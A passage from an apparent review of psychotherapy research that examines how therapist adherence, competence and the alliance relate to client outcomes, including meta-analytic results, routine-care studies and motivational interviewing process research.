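Many studies reported several correlations, but the reviewers used only one from each sample. They preferred outcomes judged by a clinician over clients' own reports, and ratings from late in therapy over early ones. Using late ratings has a drawback, because many clients will already have improved by the last few sessions, and that improvement can itself raise a rating.

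The reviewers separated the studies that took into account which therapist had treated each client from those that did not, which gave six averages.

| Rating | Therapist in the analysis? | Samples | Clients | Average *r* (95% interval) | GRADE rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | No | 37 | 2,015 | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16) | Moderate |
| Adherence | Yes | 8 | 653 | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25) | Very low |
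| Competence | No | 32 | 4,082 | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26) | Moderate |
| Competence | Yes | 7 | 517 | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.21) | Low |
| Integrity | No | 4 | 538 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) | High |
| Integrity | Yes | 3 | 405 | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.43) | Low |

Adherence was not significantly linked to client outcomes, whether or not the studies accounted for differences between therapists. Competence was significantly linked to outcomes only in studies that did not account for those differences. Integrity was significantly linked to outcomes in both kinds of study, but based on very few samples.

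The competence figure of 0.17 is more than twice the 0.07 that Webb and colleagues found. Power and colleagues suggest that older research used cruder measures, such as counting how often a therapist offered a certain kind of interpretation, which may explain part of the increase. Their stricter inclusion rules don't explain it, because the average stayed at 0.17 when they added back two competence results that they had excluded but Webb and colleagues had used. Most of the increase must come from the additional studies, or from differences in how the two teams extracted correlations from the same papers.

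### Why it matters who treated whom

Suppose one therapist's sessions score around 50 on the CTRS and her ten clients improve by about 10 points on a depression questionnaire. Another therapist's sessions score around 35, and his ten clients improve by about 5 points. Within each therapist's caseload, however, the higher-scoring sessions are no more likely to belong to the clients who improved most.

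If a researcher plots all twenty clients on one graph, the strong upward trend comes entirely from the difference between two therapists, but a standard test will treat the clients as twenty separate pieces of evidence. The therapists may differ in warmth, in experience or in the clients their clinic sends them, and any of these could explain why one therapist's clients did better.

A multilevel analysis, which Power and colleagues call hierarchical, accounts for which therapist each client saw. It usually estimates a separate baseline outcome for each therapist, so one therapist's generally good results with ten clients don't count as ten separate confirmations that high scores go with improvement. This makes the test fairer, but if that therapist's clients do better because she is more skilful, the adjustment can remove some of the effect the researcher is looking for.

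The two estimates of the link between competence and outcome, 0.17 and 0.03, come from different studies, not from the same clients analysed twice. The interval around 0.03 is wide enough to include 0.17, and chance could easily produce the gap between them. The gap therefore doesn't show that the link shrinks when researchers do the analysis properly.

Researchers also controlled for the alliance more often in the multilevel group, in three of its seven competence samples compared with only four of the 32 in the other group. Within that other group, the average competence correlation was −0.01 in the four samples with this control and 0.19 in the 28 without it. This difference wasn't significant either, but it is in the same direction as Webb and colleagues' result. Some of the drop to 0.03 may therefore be due to controlling for the alliance rather than accounting for the therapist.

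The evidence from multilevel studies is thin. Only 517 clients have taken part in the seven studies of competence that account for differences between therapists, and the reviewers judged three of those studies to have a high risk of bias.

### How much the studies disagree

The competence average of 0.17 is less useful because the studies' results differed considerably. Reviewers measure this disagreement with a statistic called I², the share of the variation between study results that chance can't explain. It was 78% for the competence average, and around 75% counts as high.

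Branson and colleagues mention two studies with very different results. Competence explained 48% of the variation in outcomes in a study of social anxiety, a very large effect for this field, but had no effect in a study of panic disorder. A rough estimate based on Power and colleagues' published figures is that the true correlation varies enough between settings that it could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5 in a new study.

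The clinical problem seems to account for some of this. Among the studies that did not account for the therapist, the average competence correlation was 0.34 for anxiety disorders, 0.25 for depression, 0.06 for trauma and −0.11 for addiction. These differences were significant overall. Correlations also varied by type of treatment, from 0.37 for cognitive therapy and 0.21 for CBT to 0.01 for motivational interviewing and −0.05 for emotion-focused therapy, in which the therapist helps clients experience and work through their feelings.

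The negative figure for addiction comes from four samples with inconsistent results, and its interval runs from −0.36 to 0.14, so it isn't evidence that skilful therapists make addiction worse. It does suggest that a link found in treating depression may not hold for other problems.

The correlation for anxiety, 0.34, is also uncertain, and here the risk is making too much of it. Power and colleagues point out that it corresponds to nearly 12% of the variation in outcomes, more than researchers have found for empathy or the alliance. But it rests on five samples, and its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.60. Webb and colleagues had found a weaker link for anxiety than for depression. The result for depression is easier to trust because three reviews have found a correlation of at least 0.25, although they share some of their studies.

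Therapists mostly used cognitive therapy and CBT for depression and anxiety, and emotion-focused therapy for trauma, so it's hard to say whether the problem or the treatment matters. Power and colleagues think competence may matter more in CBT because the therapist has more techniques to deliver. Raters may also have better scales for CBT.

### The GRADE ratings and the result for integrity

GRADE is a standard system for rating confidence in a body of evidence, from very low to high. Power and colleagues started all six averages at "high" because most of the studies used careful ratings. They then marked an average down for unexplained disagreement, wide margins of error or signs of missing studies. For questions about whether a treatment works, GRADE normally starts studies without random assignment at "low". Their GRADE ratings are therefore generous as measures of confidence that competence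 causes improvement.

The system also gives an odd result for integrity, whose average of 0.15 has the only "high" rating in the table even though it comes from four samples in three studies. The reviewers had no reason to mark it down because the samples agreed, but four samples can easily agree by chance.

The other integrity average, 0.23, is the largest of the six. Power and colleagues call it novel and noteworthy because it persisted in an analysis that included the therapist. Its three samples averaged about five therapists each, which is very few for estimating differences between therapists. It is also unclear why adherence and competence together would predict outcome when neither does alone in the same kind of analysis. Researchers use the word "integrity" inconsistently, so which average a study went into may also have depended on the label they chose.

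Nobody appears to have published a newer meta-analysis of competence and outcome. The closest is *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (2025), which covers studies comparing humanistic therapy with other therapies. Adherence made no difference to the treatments' relative effectiveness.

### What the correlations mean for clients

Correlations are easier to judge when converted to improvement rates. Suppose two-thirds of a service's clients improve, ratings and improvement both follow a bell curve, and the service splits its clients at the median session rating. The table gives the share of each half that would improve.

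| Measure and source | *r* | Variation explained | Above the median | Below the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, therapist included (Power and colleagues) | 0.03 | 0.1% | 68% | 66% |
| Competence (Webb and colleagues) | 0.07 | 0.5% | 69% | 65% |
| Competence, therapist ignored (Power and colleagues) | 0.17 | 2.9% | 72% | 62% |
| Competence in CBT for depression (Zarafonitis-Mueller and colleagues) | 0.38 | 14% | 78% | 55% |

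A correlation of 0.17 means that about ten more clients in every hundred improve with higher-rated therapists than with lower-rated ones. A health service would welcome a new treatment with an effect that size. But the correlation doesn't establish cause, so training the lower-rated therapists might not produce the same improvement.

With a correlation of 0.03, the gap is about two clients in a hundred, too small for any service to notice. The meta-analyses can't rule out either figure for therapy in general.

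Even with a correlation of 0.17, a low score would be a poor reason to expect a particular client to do badly, because 62 of every hundred clients whose sessions scored below the median would still improve.

### Comparison with the alliance

Researchers have studied the alliance far more than competence. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients. The average correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 (95% interval 0.256 to 0.299), which explains 7.7% of the variation in outcomes. Under the table's assumptions, 75% of clients with an above-median alliance would improve, compared with 59% of the rest.

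The alliance result is also much more stable than the competence result. Only 2% of the 295 alliance correlations were negative, and earlier meta-analyses, going back to 1991, put the average between 0.21 and 0.29. The estimates for competence have moved from 0.07 to 0.24 to 0.17 as reviewers changed their rules and new studies came in. The alliance correlation was almost the same for therapy over the internet.

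Researchers usually measure the alliance with a short questionnaire, with items such as "My therapist and I respect each other". Clients often fill it in. Flückiger and colleagues found that the alliance was linked to outcomes whether the client, the therapist or an observer rated it. Client ratings alone could exaggerate the link, because a client who feels better may rate both the therapist and the symptoms more favorably. The link is still a correlation, and early improvement could strengthen an alliance as well as result from one.

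A client's answers to a few questions predict the outcome at least as well as ratings from an expert who spends an hour with the recording, and probably better.

### Two readings of the same record

Webb and colleagues thought one possible explanation for their results was that adherence and competence play little role in whether symptoms change, at least in the therapies they reviewed. They also said that results varied too much across studies to rely heavily on the averages.

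Power and colleagues see their results as support for monitoring therapists. They endorse guidelines that require therapists to demonstrate competence or integrity for accreditation and employment, especially for treating depression and anxiety. They argue that the effects, though small, are about as large as those of qualities therapists already take seriously. The integrity correlation of 0.23 explains 5.3% of the variation in outcomes, compared with other reviewers' figures of 5.7% for agreement on goals, 5.3% for the therapist's genuineness and 3.1% for positive regard.

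This argument relies on the largest of six averages, which comes from three samples. If Power and colleagues had used the matching figure for competence, they would have compared 0.1% with 7.7% for the alliance. They also recommend auditing adherence, although they found no significant link between adherence and outcome in either kind of study.

Even a larger correlation would not be enough to justify monitoring. A service needs to know whether clients do better when someone scores their therapists and acts on the scores, and none of the four reviews tested that. Monitoring could be worthwhile for other reasons, such as catching therapists who aren't delivering the treatment at all, whether or not ratings correlate with outcomes.

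Webb and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for adherence in adult therapy, where twelve more years of research barely changed the average association with outcomes. For competence, it now looks too pessimistic, at least for CBT with depressed clients. Power and colleagues have good evidence that competence is positively linked to outcomes there, but much weaker evidence for a policy that covers every therapist.

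They also argue that the averages may understate how strongly ratings relate to outcomes in ordinary practice. Trials select, train and supervise their therapists closely, so few therapists score badly. Scores should vary more in routine care, which would give ratings more chance to predict outcomes.

### Studies in routine care

Branson and colleagues tested this in England's national programme for treating depression and anxiety. They followed 43 trainees on a year-long CBT course, who treated 1,247 patients during the course and the six months after it. Each trainee chose three recordings to submit for rating on the CTS-R. Average scores were between 35.5 and 39, close to the pass mark of 36, so the sample included many therapists whose scores would have kept them out of a trial. Patients filled in questionnaires on depression and anxiety at every session. During the training year, 67%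 of patients improved by more than measurement error could explain.

In *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes*, Dagnan, Thompson and colleagues (2024) found little sign of a general link between competence and outcome. But the most competent 10% of therapists had more patients than expected whose anxiety reliably improved, and the least competent 10% had more patients than expected who reliably got worse.

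If that pattern is real, a rating that couldn't rank ordinary therapists might still identify the few who do harm. But 10% of 43 therapists is about four people, and one unusual therapist could produce the whole difference. Also, only 59 of the 1,247 patients got worse on the combined measure of depression and anxiety. The finding is a good reason to run a larger study, but it isn't yet strong enough to justify dismissing a therapist.

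In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (2024), Bergvall, Linde and colleagues had 29 therapists at two Stockholm clinics each conduct a 45-minute session with a psychology student playing a patient with panic attacks and depression. Experts rated videos of these sessions on the CTS-R. Scores ranged from 28 to 54 and averaged 40.5, and about three-quarters of the therapists passed. Of the 29 therapists, 23 then treated 85 real patients.

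Role-plays solve two problems with ordinary recordings. Every therapist faces much the same patient, so nobody scores well by having an easy one. Therapists are also rated before the treatment, so a patient's improvement can't have raised their scores. But how a therapist handles a role-play about panic may be a poor guide to how they treat obsessive-compulsive disorder, the most common main diagnosis among the real patients.

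The patients improved a great deal on average, but their therapists' competence scores did not predict how much. This evidence is weaker than the number of patients suggests, because each therapist had a single score, which could predict only differences between the 23 therapists. There was also almost no difference to predict on the main measure of symptoms, where the therapists' results were very similar.

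The findings on adherence are less clear. Observers' ratings of the fifth session of each treatment were not significantly related to outcome. Therapists and patients rated adherence after the treatment had ended, and each group's ratings were significantly related to one outcome. Bergvall and colleagues call both effects negligible, at 0.03 standard deviations. That figure is probably the effect of a one-point difference on a scale that runs to 104, because an effect so small could hardly be significant with fewer than 80 patients. The test results correspond to correlations of about 0.25 and 0.38. But these were two significant results among about fifteen tests, and the ratings came from people who already knew how the treatment had gone.

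In *Practitioner competence and clinical outcomes during cognitive behavioural and cognitive-analytic guided self-help*, Power, Simmonds-Buckley and colleagues (2024) studied a much lighter treatment, in which clients work through a structured workbook with the help of short calls from a practitioner. The researchers rated one randomly chosen call for each of 94 clients with anxiety disorders, who were treated by 19 practitioners. Raters agreed very closely, with ICCs from 0.85 to 0.99.

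Competence had no significant link with anxiety, depression, daily functioning, attendance, dropping out or needing further treatment. Clients of the more competent practitioners finished with slightly more anxiety (*r* = 0.16, not significant), perhaps because they had started with more. The workbook may limit how much skill matters, and the practitioners were all qualified and closely supervised, so their scores varied little. The study was also too small to detect a weak link. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 67 clients for their correlations, but that number is only enough to detect a correlation of about 0.3 or stronger.

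Dagnan and colleagues looked at rated quality in a trial that gave adults with intellectual disabilities and depression either guided self-help or behavioural activation, in which the therapist helps the client return to rewarding activities. They had ratings for 93 of the 161 participants. Overall, quality did not predict depression afterwards. An unplanned analysis suggested that higher quality went with better results in behavioural activation and worse results in guided self-help. This difference only just reached significance, and the published coefficients seem to show the opposite pattern if higher scores on the depression scale mean more depression, as they normally do.

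## Motivational interviewing: from therapist skill to client speech to behaviour

Studies that compare a therapist's score with the client's later progress leave out what happens in between. Researchers on motivational interviewing (MI) have tried to study it, because MI includes a theory about what the client should say during the session.

People who see a counsellor about their drinking usually have mixed feelings about it. Change talk is anything they say in favour of changing, and sustain talk is anything they say in favour of carrying on. The mother with the drinks diary, for example, said that she couldn't keep doing this (change talk) and that wine was the only thing that got her through the evening (sustain talk).

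### Two ideas about how MI works

Miller and Rose's *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes two hypotheses. The technical hypothesis is that a therapist who uses MI techniques well draws out more change talk and less sustain talk, and that this shift in what clients say leads them to change their behaviour. The relational hypothesis is that the therapist's empathy and "MI spirit" help clients change, whatever techniques the therapist uses. Miller and Rose expect both to be partly true.

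The relational idea came first. Before MI existed, Miller trained nine counsellors to deliver a behavioural treatment for problem drinking, and three supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed. The ranking correlated at 0.82 with how well clients were doing six months later, and at 0.51 after two years. No meta-analysis of competence has found correlations close to these. But if each counsellor counts as one data point, the true six-month correlation could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.96.

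Early trials did not fully support the technical hypothesis. In a 1993 trial, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan randomly assigned problem drinkers to hear feedback about their drinking in one of two styles. The same counsellors delivered both, confronting clients who resisted in one and using MI in the other. Clients in the MI group voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance. Clients who resisted more drank more over the next two years. But the amount of change talk did not predict drinking, nor did it predict drug use in a later trial.

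The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein then spent three years recoding the sessions from the later trial. He sorted client statements into types and scored the strength of each. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* gives examples from his system, which scores strength from +5 to −5. "I want to cut back on using marijuana" expresses desire, while "I swear I will never use marijuana" expresses commitment. Only the strength of commitment directly predicted whether clients stayed off drugs. The best predictor was commitment that strengthened during the session, particularly near the end.

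Miller and Rose conclude that the earlier analyses counted the wrong kind of statement in the wrong part of the session. They may be right, but researchers who can choose which statements to count, how to score them and which part of the session to use have many chances to find something that predicts outcome. Later results were mixed. In one study, stated commitment predicted gambling a year later. In a study of drinkers in a hospital emergency department, statements about being able to change predicted drinking, but stated commitment did not.

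### The chain link by link

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested each link on a much larger body of evidence, 36 studies with a total of 3,025 participants. The sessions most often targeted alcohol use and averaged 42 minutes. Three-quarters of the samples were people who had not sought treatment, such as students sent for counselling after breaking campus rules.

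The reviewers asked the original researchers for raw correlations and got them for 34 of the 36 studies, so the review's averages depend less on which results the researchers chose to publish.

| Link | *r* | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Therapist to client speech, by count** | | | |
| MI-consistent behaviour and more change talk | 0.55 | 0.49 to 0.60 | 25 |
| MI-consistent behaviour and more sustain talk | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.48 | 23 |
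| MI-inconsistent behaviour and change talk | Not significant | | 24 |
| MI-inconsistent behaviour and more sustain talk | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.24 | 23 |
| **Therapist to client speech, by proportion** | | | |
| Share of MI-consistent behaviour and share of change talk | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.18 | 22 |
| Share of complex reflections and share of change talk | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Reflection-to-question ratio and share of change talk | Not significant | | 22 |
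| **Client speech to later behaviour** | | | |
| Amount of change talk and outcome | Not significant | | 24 |
| Amount of sustain talk and worse outcome | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 24 |
| Share of change talk and better outcome | 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.22 | 23 |
| **Therapist's manner to later behaviour** | | | |
| Empathy and outcome | Not significant | | 21 |
| MI spirit and outcome | Not significant | | 21 |

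The share of change talk is the number of statements for change divided by all the statements for and against it. A better outcome nearly always means less of a risky behaviour, such as heavy drinking, at follow-up.

Magill and colleagues conclude that the results support the technical hypothesis overall, but stress that the effects in the proportion measures are small and that sessions must involve more than the theory describes. If technique worked only by raising the share of change talk, its correlation with outcome would be roughly the product of the two links, 0.11 × 0.16, or 0.02. Power and colleagues' average for competence in MI was similar, at 0.01.

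### Counts and proportions

By the counts, therapists who did more of what MI recommends heard more change talk, which did not predict outcome, and more sustain talk, which was associated with worse outcomes. Multiplying the two sustain-talk associations (0.40 × 0.19) gives an indirect association of about 0.08 with worse outcomes. Taken literally, this would mean that MI-consistent therapists slightly harm their clients.

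This is probably an illusion. Trials have generally found that MI helps, though not in every setting. The sessions ran from 15 minutes to two hours, and longer sessions contain more of every kind of speech. A talkative client also gives the therapist more to reflect, so both people's counts rise together. Magill and colleagues accept that session length may explain part of the size of the correlations, but they don't think it explains all of it. They argue that good MI invites clients to explore both sides of their mixed feelings.

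Measuring change talk as a proportion of all statements for or against change removes the effect of session length. Suppose one client makes 60 statements for change and 40 against in a long session, and another makes 15 for and 5 against in a short one. The first client produces four times as much change talk, but the second has the higher proportion, 75% compared with 60%. The drawback is that a client who makes one statement for change and says nothing else about drinking scores 100%.

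A client's share of change talk predicted outcome, but change talk itself may add very little to that prediction. The share also rises when sustain talk falls, and the amount of sustain talk alone predicted outcome about as well (0.19, compared with 0.16 for the share).

Other evidence also suggests that sustain talk matters more than change talk. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* covers a trial of counselling for harmful drinking in Goa, India, where reducing sustain talk seemed to matter for later drinking but increasing change talk did not. It also describes a similar pattern in a second meta-analysis, *A multivariate meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process and outcome*, which covered 19 studies and 2,614 participants. The Goa researchers suggest that change talk may matter only with more experienced counsellors and clients with more severe alcohol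 problems, and their trial had few of either.

A transcript grader who counted hopeful statements would therefore be using the only measure of client speech in the table with no significant link to outcome. Counting the client's arguments against change would work better, but their correlation with outcome is 0.19, barely stronger than the 0.17 that Power and colleagues found for competence.

### Whether empathy makes a difference

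Neither empathy nor MI spirit predicted outcome in the meta-analysis, so it did not support the relational hypothesis. This is not evidence against the hypothesis, though, because the therapists' scores probably varied too little to predict much. Nearly all of them worked in closely supervised trials, and their average empathy score was 4.3 out of 5. Raters also agreed less about MI spirit, which would have lowered its correlation with outcome. Magill and colleagues recommend testing the hypothesis in ordinary services.

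The reviewers also asked whether empathy and MI spirit influence how well the techniques work. In 12 of 20 subgroups (60%), the link from therapist speech to client speech did not differ significantly between studies. The reviewers report this figure as the share of variation between studies that empathy and MI spirit explained, but it doesn't measure that. Half of the subgroups also contained only two or three samples, too few to show much difference. The links were about as strong when empathy was average as when it was good.

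Miller and Rose describe a more direct test from 2001, in which researchers randomly assigned problem drinkers to a form of MI that includes feedback, to nondirective counselling, or to a single feedback session. Nondirective counselling offers sympathetic listening without steering clients towards change. The MI group cut their heavy drinking more than either other group. This is good evidence that MI's techniques add something beyond sympathetic listening, though it doesn't show that they work through change talk.

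### Coding a session one utterance at a time

Totals for a whole session can't show who influenced whom, so researchers look for closer evidence with sequential coding, which records what the client says immediately after each thing the therapist says. Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, applied it to single MI sessions with 92 college students whose university had required them to attend after an alcohol incident.

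The researchers had the recordings transcribed word for word and divided into utterances, each expressing one complete thought. Four research assistants with about 40 hours of training then gave every utterance a MISC code. In a sample exchange, the therapist proposes starting with the event that led to the referral, which is coded as structuring the session. The therapist then asks what happened that night, which is coded as an open question. The student explains that drinking makes it easier to relax and meet people. This is coded as sustain talk, although the student was only answering the question and nobody had yet mentioned drinking less.

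The 92 sessions contained 29,673 utterances. A computer program counted how often each type of client utterance immediately followed each type of therapist utterance, and compared the counts with those expected by chance. After the therapist affirmed something about the student, the next utterance was change talk 40% of the time, sustain talk 5% of the time and neutral 55% of the time. Affirming was the only therapist behaviour followed by both more change talk and less sustain talk than expected. Open questions and reflections were followed by more of both, and closed questions and giving information by less of both.

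Therapists choose when to affirm, so this finding may not mean that trainers should tell them to do it more often. Suppose a student says she hasn't had a drink since Sunday, the therapist says that must have taken effort, and she replies that she wants to keep going. The coder records an affirmation followed by change talk, but she was already talking about change and might well have continued anyway. The analysis looked only at the therapist's statement and the client's reply, so it didn't account for what the client had said just before.

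The statistical tests also treat thousands of utterances as independent evidence, although they came from 92 students and eight therapists. Outcome studies have the same problem when they ignore which therapist treated which client.

The finding about affirmations has not held up well elsewhere. Dobber, Latour and colleagues (2020), in *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, coded 66 sessions with 14 patients who had schizophrenia or a related disorder and had relapsed after stopping their medication. Change talk followed about 70% of questions and reflections about taking medication, but only about 6% of utterances in a category that included affirming patients and emphasising their control over the decision.

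Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, found a similar pattern in 35 sessions with four clients who had alcohol or cannabis problems. Therapists asked 354 questions about changing, and change talk immediately followed 186 of them (about 52%), compared with about 37 expected by chance. They asked 277 questions about not changing, and sustain talk immediately followed 129 of them, compared with about 17 expected by chance. These associations are very strong, but they mostly show that people tend to answer the question they are asked.

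The result also depends on which utterances count as "MI-consistent". Gosens and colleagues left questions and reflections out of that category, and change talk followed 11% of the utterances in it, about the same as for therapist utterances in general. If they had included every question and reflection, the figure would have been about 15%, and MI-consistent behaviour would have appeared to elicit change talk. Some researchers count open questions as MI-consistent, while others treat them as neutral.

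### Testing the whole chain

*Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* (Hogan, Catley and colleagues, 2020) traced the chain from therapist to client speech to behaviour in a single group of 62 patients. The outcome measure was unusually objective because an electronic cap on each patient's pill bottle recorded the time of every opening. The researchers used these records to compare the share of doses taken on time in the week before the MI session and the week after.

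Therapists who used more MI-consistent methods again heard more change talk and more sustain talk. But the share of change talk was lower, while the meta-analysis had found a small positive link between these methods and that share. None of the measures of speech or MI spirit predicted changes in how reliably patients took their pills.

The study was small and covered only a week after the session. Many patients were already taking most of their pills on time, which left little room to improve, and people can miss doses for reasons unrelated to motivation. Hogan and colleagues suggest that therapist and client may influence each other. A reluctant client, for instance, may prompt a good therapist to reflect more and ask more open questions, so some of the sessions that look most skilful may be those with the most difficult clients.

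### A sign of change or a cause of it

Experiments can test the first half of the chain because researchers can assign therapists to behave in a certain way, as the 1993 trial did. Researchers can't assign clients to mean what they say, so the evidence for the second half is almost entirely correlational. Magill and colleagues mostly used correlations that weren't adjusted for what clients were like beforehand. People who enjoy drinking and don't want to stop will probably produce more sustain talk and also drink more six months later, whatever happens in the session. However, Miller and Rose cite a study at one site of a large alcohol trial in which change talk and sustain talk both predicted later drinking, even after the researchers accounted for clients' earlier drinking and readiness to change. Clients' starting points may therefore not explain the whole link.

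Miller and Rose themselves doubt that saying the words makes people change, since chanting "I will change" a hundred times would be unlikely to work. They think it plausible that a good session leads the client to a private decision, which then leads to both the change talk and the later behaviour.

If so, change talk is a useful sign only while clients produce it for that reason. A therapist can easily elicit it from a client who hasn't decided to change. Dobber and colleagues describe sessions in which therapists obtained change talk with questions such as "You're sleeping well, aren't you, on these medications?" The researchers did not count the answers as a possible cause of change, but a coder who was only tallying statements might have.

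Pressing for commitment can also backfire. In the trial that Amrhein recoded, Miller's manual required therapists to present feedback partway through the session and to ask for a commitment to a plan at the end. For the 72% of clients who did well, commitment grew fairly steadily. Among the rest, it weakened during the feedback, recovered, and then fell to zero when the therapist asked for the plan. Miller and Rose think these clients weren't ready, and that a skilful therapist would have noticed and slowed down. But the manual required therapists to carry on, so they would have earned credit for doing so if they were rated on adherence to it.

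## Why the correlation is weak: rival explanations and the studies that test them

Ratings of competence correlate weakly with client outcomes, and ratings of adherence hardly correlate at all. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is poor measurement, in which case skill matters more than the average correlations suggest, and rating more sessions would help to show it. Another is that the techniques themselves do little for clients, in which case rating them better wouldn't help clients either.

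### Noisy scores

Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome measure)

If the CTRS has a reliability of 0.59, the ICC from its early test, and the depression questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.21, because measurement error multiplies it by the square root of 0.59 × 0.85, or about 0.71. The largest review's average correlation of 0.17 for competence would then imply a true correlation of 0.24, or 0.20 using the pooled ICC of 0.82 instead of 0.59. Disagreement between raters therefore lowers the observed correlation, but not by a large amount.

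The correction is much bigger if the rating is meant to measure how good a therapist usually is. A single CTRS score has a reliability of only about 0.15 for that purpose, because the same therapist's scores vary so much from session to session. An observed correlation of 0.17 would then imply a true correlation of 0.48. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the variation between sessions is real, and clients presumably benefit from the skill their therapist shows in their own sessions rather than from the therapist's average. Many studies also rated more than one session.

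If noise were the main problem, studies that rated a larger share of the sessions should find stronger correlations. Power and colleagues tested for this and found no significant effect, though they had few studies for such a test. Noise also can't explain why the correlation for adherence is so weak, because dividing their average of 0.06 by 0.71 to correct for noise still gives less than 0.09.

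The formula assumes that raters' errors are unrelated to how the client is doing. If raters score therapists more generously when a client is cheerful and cooperative, their errors could push the correlation up instead of down.

### Too little variation among therapists

Correlations also shrink when everyone scores about the same, and trials select and supervise their therapists closely. The loss depends on *u*, the spread of scores in the trial divided by the spread among therapists in general:

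trial *r* = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the correlation is 0.30 among therapists in general and trial therapists' scores are spread half as widely, the correlation in the trial falls to 0.16, close to the average in the largest review. Restricted range could therefore make a moderately strong link look weak even without noise.

Studying therapists who were not selected for a trial can test whether restricted range explains the weak correlation. The routine-care studies in England and Stockholm did this and found little sign of a general link between competence and outcome. Restricted range may still weaken the correlation in trials, but these results make it hard to accept as the whole explanation.

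Some trials do find a strong link. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012) used data from a trial at several centres. Five trained raters watched videotapes of two sessions per patient, and other assessors judged how the patients had done. Competence predicted overall improvement (coefficient 0.79) and scores on a social anxiety scale (0.59). This study is probably the source of the 48% figure that Branson and colleagues quote.

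Ginzburg and colleagues used a scale written specifically for cognitive therapy of social anxiety. A general scale such as the CTRS may miss some of the skills that matter for a particular problem. If so, the correlation is weak partly because of which skills the scales cover, and neither correction would fix that.

### Clients who were already getting better

Clients who are already improving can make their therapists look more skilled, especially when raters score late sessions. This would make even the weak correlation overstate how much skill helps clients, so it doesn't explain why the correlation is weak.

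In 1990 Robert DeRubeis and Michael Feeley dealt with the problem in a study of 25 depressed clients in cognitive therapy. They rated the second session and counted only the improvement that came after it. Clients improved more if the therapist had used more of the therapy's "concrete" methods, such as setting an agenda and following it. The alliance in the second session didn't predict later improvement, but later in treatment, clients who had already improved had better alliances.

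In *The Temporal Relation of Adherence and Alliance to Symptom Change* (Feeley, DeRubeis and Gelfand, 1999), the same researchers repeated the test on a new group of 25 depressed patients from a trial in St Paul, Minnesota. They stated their predictions beforehand. Two trained undergraduates rated each recording without knowing which session it was or how the patient had fared.

| Rating of session 2 | Correlation with later improvement |
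|---|---|
| Concrete methods of cognitive therapy | 0.39 |
| Abstract methods, such as discussing the patient's general beliefs | 0.06 |
| Therapist's warmth and empathy | −0.07 |
| Alliance | −0.27 |

Only the first correlation was significant, and only on a one-sided test. It would narrowly miss significance on the more usual two-sided test, and its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.68. This result would count for little on its own, but it deserves more weight because the researchers had predicted it from their earlier study. The link also held when they controlled for the other three ratings.

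Feeley and his co-authors also checked the opposite direction. Patients' earlier improvement did not significantly predict how much their therapists used concrete methods in weeks 7 to 9 or weeks 10 to 12, so there was little sign that recovering patients were making their therapists look more adherent.

Even when the therapist's technique is measured before the patient improves, a third factor could cause both. An organised, cooperative patient may let the therapist get through a full agenda in the second session, and may also be likely to recover. Feeley and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A study of 57 depressed patients in cognitive therapy addressed it by comparing each patient's sessions with one another. Patients improved more by the next session when the therapist had used cognitive methods more than was usual for that patient. Lasting traits such as being organised can't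 explain this pattern, though a good week still might.

These studies measured adherence. Daniel Strunk, Melissa Brotman, DeRubeis and Steven Hollon ran a similar study of competence with 60 depressed patients in a trial. Early in treatment, therapists' competence predicted how much patients improved from one session to the next. According to Ohio State University's *Therapist competence matters and more for some patients than others*, competence mattered more for patients who were also anxious or whose depression had started early in life. Strunk suggested that, if other researchers confirm the result, clinics should send such patients to their highest-rated therapists.

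Don, Driessen and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence*, list three successful replications of the adherence finding and one failure, in depressed patients with diabetes. They also failed to replicate it themselves in data from a trial in Amsterdam, where adherence over the first five sessions had a correlation of −0.05 with later improvement (51 patients, 95% interval −0.35 to 0.25).

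The Amsterdam therapists rated their own adherence with a single mark out of 10 after each session. A therapist can sincerely believe a session followed the manual when an observer would disagree. The interval is also wide enough to include a modest positive link. This result is a reason to be cautious about the earlier studies, but not to dismiss them.

The most direct test is to raise therapists' competence and see whether their clients do better. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* describes a randomised trial by Weck and colleagues in which trainees treated patients with major depression. Independent raters scored sessions on the items of the cognitive therapy scale. Some therapists received their scores with brief suggestions for improvement, and others did not. The feedback improved therapists' competence but did not lead to a greater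 reduction in depression or better alliances.

This result doesn't rule out a small effect of competence, which would be very hard to detect this way. If feedback raised competence by half a standard deviation and the correlation of 0.17 were entirely causal, patients would improve by an extra 0.085 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 4,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The result does count against the larger effects that the corrections for noise and restricted range suggest.

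### The alliance and other common factors

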